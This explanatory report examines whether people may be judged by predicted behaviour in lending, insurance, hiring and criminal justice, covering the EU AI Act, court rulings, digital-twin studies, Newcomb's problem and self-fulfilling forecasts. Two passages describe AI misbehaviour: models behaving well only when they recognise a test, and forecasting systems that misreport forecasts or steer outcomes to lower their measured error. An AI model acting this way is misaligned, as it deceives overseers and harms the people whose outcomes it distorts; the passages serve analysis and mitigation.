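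The usual defence of using predictions to refuse people loans or jobs is that refusing a benefit differs from imposing a harm. Rejected applicants are no worse off than before, and lenders and employers don't owe everyone a loan or a job. An employer with one vacancy also has to reject all but one applicant, and can't divide the job according to how well each is predicted to perform. But it can often rely partly on what applicants do instead of on predictions, for example by asking them to do a sample of the work. Rejected applicants have a stronger complaint if the employer ignored such evidence and judged them by the sound of their voice.

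Whether a treatment refuses a benefit or imposes a harm depends on what we compare it with. A $600 premium with a $100 discount for safe drivers produces the same prices as a $500 premium with a $100 surcharge for risky ones. In punishment, what a person deserves provides a natural baseline, so a sentence shorter than that is a benefit, but insurance has no such baseline.

A refusal can also do serious harm. An applicant refused by one lender may lose only an afternoon, but if every lender uses the same score, the applicant may be unable to buy a home. A very high premium can make it impossible to drive legally where the law requires insurance. Even a benefit reserved for low-risk people can be unfair. Jorgensen warns that if courts waived bail only for them, most of the people left in jail would be disadvantaged, and the public might lose interest in helping them.

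### Luck and the case for disposition

Judging people by their acts may be less fair than it has seemed so far, because the consequences of acts depend partly on luck. Suppose two people text while driving on the same stretch of road, and a cyclist happens to ride in front of one of them and is killed. Both made the same choice, but only the driver who hit the cyclist could face prison for causing a death. In the 1970s, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem "moral luck".

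Luck can make a person's record misleading. If texting while driving carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash each time, someone who does it once a day for a year has about a 96% chance of avoiding one. Another driver might text once and kill someone. A system that judged drivers by results would punish only the second driver, although the first took the same risk 365 times.

No-claims discounts often fail to separate safer drivers from riskier ones. A driver with a 5% chance of making a claim each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one, and a driver with twice that risk still has a 59% chance. An insurer that looked only at claims would give both drivers the same discount more often than not. A monitor that recorded how they drove would probably tell them apart much sooner, because it would collect evidence on every trip.

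The best objection is that this argument supports judging people for the risks they take, whether or not any harm results. Texting while driving is still an act, and a court can punish it without predicting whether the driver will do it again.

To justify judging people for a disposition they have never acted on, we would have to appeal to luck in their circumstances. Suppose one clerk steals from the till, while another would have stolen but happened to get a job without a till. Punishing only the first may seem unfair. But a disposition also depends on luck, including the parents someone had and whether they grew up around violence. If luck is a reason to disregard what people did, it is also a reason to disregard their dispositions.

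The luck argument is more convincing for insurance, where the aim is to spread the cost of accidents rather than to decide who deserves blame. Charging every driver for the risk they pose is kinder than leaving the unlucky to pay for their own crashes.

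## What does the law allow?

In most cases, the law lets lenders, insurers, employers and courts act on predicted conduct, subject to conditions. The European Union comes closest to a general rule against it. According to *Recital 42* of the EU's 2024 AI Act, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and never on AI predictions based solely on facts such as their nationality, number of children, level of debt or type of car. But a recital only explains the purpose of a law, and the binding rule is much narrower.

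### The EU ban on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The ban doesn't cover predictions of default, car accidents or job performance.

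Nearly any AI risk score for an individual involves profiling, so how far the ban reaches depends on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of what the ban covers and what it does not.

| System | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned |
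| Police score children partly by the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends | Probably banned |
| Tax officials look for likely criminals by dual nationality, place of birth and number of children | Normally banned |
| A judge deciding on pretrial detention consults a tool trained on criminal histories, age, income and employment | Allowed |
| Officials deciding on early release use a profile to support their assessment of past crimes and conduct | Allowed |
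| Police estimate which neighbourhoods will have more burglaries | Allowed |

The pretrial example is hard to reconcile with the recital. The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. At a detention hearing, those facts concern the crime the defendant is accused of, but the score predicts future crimes. The Commission in effect lets evidence of the alleged crime justify that prediction. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a stricter view.

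The Commission says that adding facts to a profile avoids the ban only if those facts are "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban does not cover administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, or companies that check customers for fraud to protect their own interests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that systems used exclusively for national security fall outside the Act altogether.

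### Social scoring, credit and insurance

Article 5(1)(c) bans some forms of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment that is either

- in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or
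- unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

In one of the Commission's examples, a city rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little. Returning a book late is an observed action, so the ban limits what others may do with a record of people's acts, as well as protecting people from being judged on their dispositions.

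Ordinary credit scoring is allowed if it uses relevant financial facts, such as income, expenses and debts, and complies with consumer law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders from using social network data or sensitive data, such as health records, to assess creditworthiness. A credit agency that judged home loan applicants by unrelated personal characteristics could break the social-scoring ban.

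Insurers may raise a driver's premium because a monitor recorded speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risky driving. But the Commission's examples of banned scoring include a life insurer that gets a customer's spending data from a bank and uses it to set the premium or refuse cover, even though the data is irrelevant to eligibility for the policy.

The credit-based scores that American car insurers use would be a difficult case under these rules. Payment records seem unrelated to driving, yet they predict claims. The Commission objects to data with "no apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation. If a correlation counts as a connection, the ban would exclude little of the data that insurers want to use. If insurers have to explain the connection, the ban might exclude credit history, since nobody has established why it predicts claims.

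A surcharge may still fall under the ban if it is called a discount. The Commission notes that rewarding some people can mean treating others less favourably, though it accepts that an online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

### Later deadlines for high-risk systems

The Act permits many other scoring systems but classes them as high-risk. These include AI used for credit scoring, hiring, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing the risk of reoffending. Car insurance isn't on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, make the systems suitably accurate and allow for human oversight.

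These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. The EU cited delays in technical standards and national preparations. The regulation didn't postpone the bans on social scoring and crime prediction, which have applied since February 2, 2025.

A high-risk system already in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without taking on these duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

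### When a credit score is itself a decision

Older EU rules already apply to credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

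*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that lenders made the decisions.

The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. Without this ruling, the agency could have said it made no decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked.

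The Court described scoring as placing someone in a group of similar people and assuming that person will behave like the others. It objected to letting the score automatically determine the outcome, not to scoring itself. A lender that seriously considers other evidence may therefore avoid Article 22 even if it uses the same score.

The Commission later proposed weakening Article 22. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states dropped that proposal. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

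A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what people are entitled to know. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

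According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of the ruling, an agency must describe what it actually did clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A suitable explanation might describe how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

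The explanation doesn't have to offer a way to improve the score. An agency could satisfy the duty by telling a person that nothing they could have changed would have made a difference.

### "What they do, not who they are"

The US Supreme Court stated a principle much like Recital 42 in *Buck v. Davis* (2017). A Texas jury had sentenced Duane Buck to death for murder, which it could do only if it found that he was likely to commit more violent crimes. His own lawyer called a psychologist whose report treated being Black as a factor that made future violence more likely.

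The Court ruled that Buck's lawyer had failed him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are", and that punishing someone for an unchangeable characteristic contradicts this principle. But under the Texas system, which the Court had upheld in 1976, a jury could still sentence someone to death partly because of a prediction of future danger, provided that the prediction didn't rely on race.

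In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a year before *Buck*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him a high risk. He received six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, that the score judged him by what a group had done, and that it unlawfully took his sex into account.

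The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score, and the judge had also considered other facts about him. The court accepted the use of sex as well, because it made the predictions more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the broad principle in *Buck*, since most people can't choose their sex any more than their race. However, US constitutional law treats racial classifications more strictly.

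Under *Loomis*, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score can't be the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Under these limits, a judge shouldn't add months to a sentence because of a score, as the judge in Paul Zilly's case did.

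The limits are hard to apply, however, because the court also let judges use scores to identify low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison. If two people commit the same crime and only the one with the low score avoids prison, the score has helped determine who goes to prison.

The principle in *Buck* doesn't apply to pretrial detention because US courts don't classify it as punishment. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets judges detain dangerous defendants before trial, on the ground that it aimed to protect the public. A defendant can therefore lose months of freedom because of a prediction.

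### Notices to borrowers and job applicants

US law focuses more on making lenders explain their predictions about borrowers than on restricting those predictions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

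If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant more rights. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four main factors that lowered the score (five if recent applications for credit were one of them). The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

These notices can still be uninformative. Under the official commentary on the credit rules, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had not lived at the address long enough. The Austrian phone customer is entitled to a fuller explanation.

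Two lawsuits test how far older laws protect job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred employers that used its hiring platform rejected him. He argues its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers make the decisions.

In 2024, a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. This resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning in *SCHUFA*, since in both cases a company that supplied assessments said its customers were responsible for the results. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, but didn't decide whether the tools discriminate.

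The case against Eightfold, another hiring-software company, is about notice. Two applicants sued it in California in January 2026. They claim that it compiles reports about jobseekers and scores their chances of success from zero to five without letting them see or correct the results. They argue that these reports are consumer reports, like credit reports. If so, employers would have to show applicants a report before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it works with information from applicants and employers.

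The applicants in the Eightfold case could win even if the company's scores are accurate and it treats every group equally. In the Workday case, Mobley has to show discrimination, and giving applicants better notice wouldn't be a defence to that claim.

### Discrimination rules in retreat

Mobley's case relies partly on disparate impact law, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. An employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and evidence that the test is accurate helps with this defence. Applicants can still win against an accurate test if the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that did less harm.

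The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The CFPB moved to drop them from its credit regulations that November, and the Justice Department removed them from its regulations for recipients of federal funds in December. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue employers.

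Colorado has also moved away from a general duty to prevent discrimination. In 2024, it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a law signed on May 14, 2026, replaced the 2024 law before it took effect and dropped that duty.

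Colorado's new AI law applies to technology that companies use to make important decisions about people. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, companies must disclose their use of this technology, and people who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. EPIC criticises the law's many exemptions and notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

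### Few rules depend on act or disposition

| Rule | What mainly matters |
|---|---|
| EU ban on crime prediction | Whether the assessment rests on facts about a criminal act or only on a profile |
| *Buck v. Davis* | Whether punishment responds to conduct or to an unchangeable trait |
| EU ban on social scoring | Whether the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Accuracy, data quality and human oversight |
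| GDPR and *SCHUFA* | Whether an automated score effectively decides |
| *Loomis* | How much weight the judge gives the score, and what warnings come with it |
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling, US adverse-action notices, Eightfold case | Notice and explanation |
| US disparate-impact law, Workday case | Harm to protected groups, and whether the employer can justify it |
| Colorado's new law | Notice, correction and human review |

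Only the first two rules in the table directly distinguish acts from dispositions, and both concern crime. The law allows more use of prediction in lending, insurance and hiring, which fits the moral difference between punishing someone and setting a price. Some rules require a score to predict well. German law, for example, lets companies use a score to decide on a contract only if its inputs are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not all address data.

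### Should governments ban risk profiling?

Amnesty International wants a much broader ban than the EU's. On June 10, 2026, it called on governments to stop using risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Its report *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. Amnesty objects in the report that profiling targets people mainly because of group probabilities rather than behaviour that concretely indicates fraud or crime. For other areas, it recommends safeguards such as transparency and redress.

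The proposed ban would apply even if a human made the final decision, which would remove the main way around the EU's ban. It would also cover systems that apply rules written by hand, which the AI Act doesn't count as AI.

Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, because no technical correction can remove the social inequality behind past records. It also argues that the predictions are scientifically unsound, and that good enough data for predicting crime or benefit fraud "does not and will never exist".

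The point about discrimination is stronger than the one about accuracy. Bail tools separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, though imperfectly, and an absolute claim about all future data is hard to defend. Amnesty's claim that governments have published little evidence that these systems work in practice is easier to defend, because a system can predict fairly well without improving decisions.

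The case for regulation is that some predictions are useful and their faults can be corrected. The Commission argues that crime prediction can help authorities with few resources prevent offences, though it acknowledges that such tools may reinforce bias and overlook individual circumstances. It cites OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and that an investigation found it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The tool also relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. Supporters of regulation can point out that inspectors found the faults, while critics can respond that people had already received wrong scores by then.

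In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants stronger rules. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee accepts that AI can benefit human rights, but it heard evidence of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. It criticises a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which no single body coordinates regulation. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm, which is often the developer.

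A ban on predictive scores would be easier to carry out for benefit fraud than for bail. A welfare agency can check claims at random, or investigate when someone's declared income doesn't match their tax record. But a judge without a score would still have to predict what a defendant might do, unless the law also stopped courts from detaining people on that basis.

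## What changes if the predictor is far more capable?

Many objections to scoring people depend on how often the scores are wrong, so more accurate AI could weaken those objections. On questions about public events from May to August 2026, the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus finished in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters. Predicting whether a particular borrower will repay is a different task, because the polls and news reports that help forecasters predict an election generally don't exist for one borrower.

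### How well AI predicts a particular person

One approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model that receives information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults this way. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours, and participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers hid from the model the answers they wanted it to predict. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again.

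| What the model predicted | From demographics alone | From interview and surveys | The person's own consistency after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (exact matches) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added very little. The interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic predictions and people's own consistency. But even with this data, the model's predictions of what people did in games with money were no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. In one of these games, a player decides how much money to return to a stranger who has trusted them with it, which is closer to repaying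 a loan than any survey question is.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for twins given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. When the same people took part in 19 new studies, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their twins' answers. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, these twins scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the correlation above 0.23. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due more to the questions than to the models, since Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other statements about the same person's life and views.

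Twins can also get the average right while being wrong about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used twins to repeat 12 behavioural experiments. In one, on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the twins showed an effect of roughly the right size. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Such twins might still help a company test an advert, but they would not help a lender decide about one applicant.

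Training a model on human behaviour makes it better at predicting what people do. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on more than a million answers and choices. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its scores imply that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

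Centaur makes these predictions one step at a time, after seeing the person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let it play on its own in a game where one of two options is rewarded more often until the odds suddenly reverse. People notice and switch, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the same option. Predicting that people will repeat their last choice can be right most of the time and still miss the switch. Lenders have the same difficulty, because the borrower they most need to identify is one who has always paid on time and is about to stop.

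More capable general-purpose models may not be better at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on choices by more than 208,000 participants and found that the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The gap between models with and without this training is growing in newer models. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference.

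Companies may already hold enough data to build digital twins of their customers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from answers to a long-running German household survey instead of special interviews, and the best twins reached a correlation of 0.59 on questions the models hadn't seen. Social media posts seem less useful. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found that giving GPT-4 and other older models someone's Facebook posts didn't consistently help them reproduce that person's answers to a personality questionnaire. The models often gave answers near the middle for people with unusually high or low scores, whom an employer might most want to identify.

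Predictions of life events have improved somewhat. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. The model correctly predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage or a change of job, 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a standard machine-learning method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the standard method, so most of the improvement was in timing. Some of these events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows the start.

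None of these studies tested whether AI can predict loan defaults, missed court dates or job performance.

### Newcomb's problem

A predictor that reliably foresees one person's choice is still hypothetical, but philosophers have argued about one since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Whether the closed box holds the million as a reward depends only on the person's predicted choice. The predictor has already put the money in if it expected the person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected them to take both.

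Evidential reasoning favours the act that would be the best news about how much the person will get. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the person makes, the average winnings are

- closed box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

People who take one box average more than people who take both once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't need to be nearly perfect. At 90% accuracy, people who take one box average $900,000, and people who take both average $101,000.

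Under causal reasoning, a person should choose the act that would bring about the best result. Nothing they do now can change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. This argument holds however much the predictor improves.

Evidential and causal reasoning differ on how much an act changes the chance of a reward, and so on how strong the incentive to act well is. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, people who take one box have a 90% chance of finding the million, and people who take both have a 10% chance. The choice therefore makes a difference of 80 percentage points under evidential reasoning, but none under causal reasoning, because it comes too late to affect the prediction.

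Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that although people who take one box end up richer, this doesn't show that they chose well. If a predictor pays people well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. The people who took both boxes never had a million dollars available to them. Similarly, if an employer promoted everyone it expected to flatter the boss, the flatterers' success wouldn't show that flattery is good work.

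This reply is convincing about the moment of choice. But before the prediction, even causal reasoning favours becoming someone who takes one box, because that change would cause the predictor to put in the million. Both sides can therefore agree that a good predictor gives people a reason to change their dispositions in advance, though they disagree about what to do once the prediction has been made.

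### When it pays to be trustworthy

Borrowers, unlike people facing a closed box, already know they have the money when they decide whether to repay. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is stranded in a desert, and the only passing driver will take them home in return for a reward. The traveller can pay only on arrival and cannot lie convincingly. Once home, a purely self-interested traveller would have no reason to pay. The driver can tell this from the traveller's face and drives away.

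Evidential reasoning doesn't solve this problem. A traveller who is already home knows that the driver stopped, so paying would provide no further evidence of a good outcome. The traveller benefits from being the sort of person who will pay, but must be that sort of person before the driver decides.

Whether it pays to acquire this disposition depends on how well the driver reads people. Let V be the value of the lift, c the reward and p the driver's chance of judging a traveller correctly. A trustworthy traveller can expect p × (V − c), and an untrustworthy one (1 − p) × V. Trustworthiness pays if

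p > V / (2V − c)

If the lift is worth $10,000 and the reward is $100, the driver needs to be right only slightly more than 50% of the time. With a reward of $5,000, the figure rises to 67%.

A loan is a harder case, because repaying it costs the borrower nearly as much as they gained. Suppose a borrower values having $1,000 now at $1,200 and must later repay $1,100. If the lender could not punish default, it would have to judge borrowers correctly more than 92% of the time for honest borrowers to do better on average than dishonest ones. Credit scores are nowhere near this accurate, which is one reason lenders also need late fees, lawsuits and a shared record of missed payments. Borrowers may also find it difficult to change their character, though they can sometimes get the same result by setting up an automatic payment.

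In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that people can benefit from being trustworthy even if others can only partly read their dispositions. Suppose two strangers each get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they don't deal with each other. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets $3 and leaves the partner with nothing. Half the population is trustworthy and cooperates only with people who seem trustworthy.

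| | Trustworthy people average | Cheats average |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy pairs recognise each other 80% of the time, and cheats fool trustworthy people 20% of the time | $1.30 | $1.20 |
| The figures are 70% and 30% | $1.20 | $1.30 |

In this example, trustworthy people do better than cheats if they recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only one person in five were trustworthy, they would have to do so more than six times as often. A better predictor could therefore make honesty more rewarding, which is probably the best argument for judging dispositions.

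Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed, because it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A man threatened by robbers might rationally take a drug that makes him indifferent to threats, but he may then act foolishly under its influence. A lender doesn't need to settle this question, since it benefits when borrowers repay, whether or not repaying is rational. The lender has more reason to worry about people who can look trustworthy without being so, because they gain the most.

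AI developers have the same worry about their own models. They test a model in simulated situations before releasing it, and trust it with real tasks partly because of how it behaved. Some models can recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass, just as a driver who was careful only while the insurer was monitoring them would earn a discount. Good results are therefore stronger evidence when a model can't easily tell tests from ordinary use.

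### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Whether a capable predictor gives people an incentive to act well depends on what information it uses. Suppose 10 of 100 younger drivers and 90 of 100 older drivers will drive carefully. One insurer gives a $1,000 rebate to all the older drivers and none of the younger ones. Another uses a predictor based on how each driver makes decisions, which is right about 90% of the drivers in each age group.

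| | Predicts from age | Predicts from each driver's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a rebate: careful younger driver | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of a rebate: careless younger driver | 0% | 10% |
| Chance of a rebate: careful older driver | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of a rebate: careless older driver | 100% | 10% |
| Value of becoming a careful driver before the prediction | $0 | $800 |

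Across all 200 drivers, both insurers give the rebate to 90% of careful drivers and 10% of careless ones. An auditor who looked only at these rates couldn't tell the insurers apart. But a younger driver who resolves to be careful can improve their chances only with the second insurer. Evidential reasoning can't create an incentive with the first, because younger drivers know their age, so they already know they won't get a rebate.

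A predictor that tracks people's choices can restore the incentive to act well, as long as people can change before it makes its prediction. The incentive lasts if an insurer, for example, makes a new prediction every year. A predictor that relies on traits people didn't choose can't create this incentive, however accurate it becomes. Many traits are partly within people's control. Someone can learn to be less impulsive, but perhaps only slowly, and a lender that measured impulsiveness directly would do little to reward the effort until it worked.

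### Which objections would survive

The main objections to judging people by predictions would fare differently if errors became rare.

| Objection | If errors became rare |
|---|---|
| Many of the people penalised would have done nothing wrong | Lapses, but slowly for rare crimes |
| Mistakes fall more heavily on one group | Mostly lapses |
| New evidence could easily overturn the prediction | Lapses |
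| The score reflects what similar people did | Lapses only if the predictor reads the person's own decisions |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as arrest instead of crime | Remains |
| Nobody should face punishment for something they haven't done | Remains |
| People can't avoid the facts that count against them | Remains for unchosen traits |
| The prediction may help cause the outcome | Remains, and may get worse |
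| Prediction requires intrusive surveillance | Remains, and may get worse |

Even a very accurate predictor would make many mistakes about rare crimes. A predictor might flag 99% of the people who would commit a violent crime and only 1% of everybody else. If 3% of defendants would commit such a crime, about three-quarters of the flags would be correct. If only one in a thousand would, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. As predictors improve, the case for jailing people because they were flagged would therefore get stronger much sooner for common offences than for the rare atrocities that people most want to prevent.

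Unequal error rates would matter less because there would be fewer errors. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, the tool wrongly flagged 40% and 17% of the people who wouldn't reoffend. If 99% of its flags were correct and it caught 99% of reoffenders, those rates would fall to 1% and 0.4%. The first group's rate would still be 2.3 times the second's, but few people in either group would be wrongly flagged.

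Greater accuracy doesn't correct a poorly chosen prediction target. A perfect predictor of rearrest would reproduce every bias in whom the police arrest, and its perfect record might make people less likely to question it.

Greater accuracy also can't make someone deserve punishment before they act. Suppose the police know for certain from a predictor that a man will commit an assault next week unless somebody intervenes. This is a good reason to warn the victim, watch the man or offer him help, but he hasn't assaulted anyone. The case for detaining him as a precaution becomes much stronger, and anyone who opposes such detention however accurate the prediction must accept some assaults that the police could have prevented. But milder measures would often be enough if the police knew where and when the danger would arise.

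If the police prevent the assault, nobody can check whether it would have happened. The selective labels problem would therefore remain, and a predictor that was always right about people left free could still be wrong about some of those detained.

Better prediction might also require people to reveal more about themselves. The interviews by Park and colleagues covered family life and experiences of arrest. Deleting 80% of each transcript at random lowered the accuracy of predicted survey answers only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a predictor may not need a full interview. But lenders and insurers would still have a reason to ask for one, and applicants who refused might seem to be hiding something.

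If predictions became accurate enough, insurance would no longer spread the cost of bad luck. At present, even among high-risk drivers, the many who make no claim in a year help pay for the few who do. An insurer that could foresee exactly who would crash could charge those few the full cost of their accidents and the rest almost nothing. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued more generally in 1971 that information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they can insure themselves. Regulators might therefore have to forbid insurers from using some accurate predictions.

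### Forecasts that make themselves true

A capable predictor could also become more accurate by making people more predictable. Suppose an employment office offers a jobseeker a training course if its AI system forecasts a good chance of finding work. If the system forecasts 60%, the jobseeker gets the course, and 60% of people who take it find work. If it forecasts 5%, the jobseeker doesn't get the course, and 5% of people in that position find work. Both forecasts match the outcomes, but the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the second. A system that chose its forecast to minimise this error would keep the jobseeker off the course.

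Ordinary scorecards don't choose forecasts for their effect on outcomes, because developers fit them to past records and the models don't compare the effects of different forecasts. A more capable system might do so if it searched possible forecasts for the one likely to score best. Developers could also produce this behaviour unintentionally if they tried many versions of a system and kept the ones with the best records, because they would tend to select versions whose forecasts changed outcomes in ways that made those forecasts more accurate. A system trained only on old cases, where its forecasts had no influence, might also behave differently once its forecasts began to affect outcomes.

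The forecasts' influence could be hard to detect because, as Perdomo shows, the records can look the same as they would if the forecasts had changed nothing.

The office could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the course and one without. If the system reported its true estimates, 60% with the course and 5% without, the office would offer the course. But a system optimised only for low error could report 4% and 5%. The office would then decide against the course, the 5% forecast would prove accurate, and nobody would test the 4% forecast.

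Occasionally assigning people at random would expose this, though some jobseekers would miss a course that would have helped them. Another solution is to use two systems and score each by the other's error minus its own. Neither system then gains by making the jobseeker easier to predict, because that lowers both errors. Suppose the office also acts on the higher of the two forecasts for each option. If one system gives a false forecast of 4% for the course and the other gives its true estimate of 60%, the jobseeker still gets onto the course, and the false forecast counts against the system that gave it. This works only if both systems have the same information. Otherwise, the better-informed system could still gain by steering the office towards the option where its advantage was greatest.
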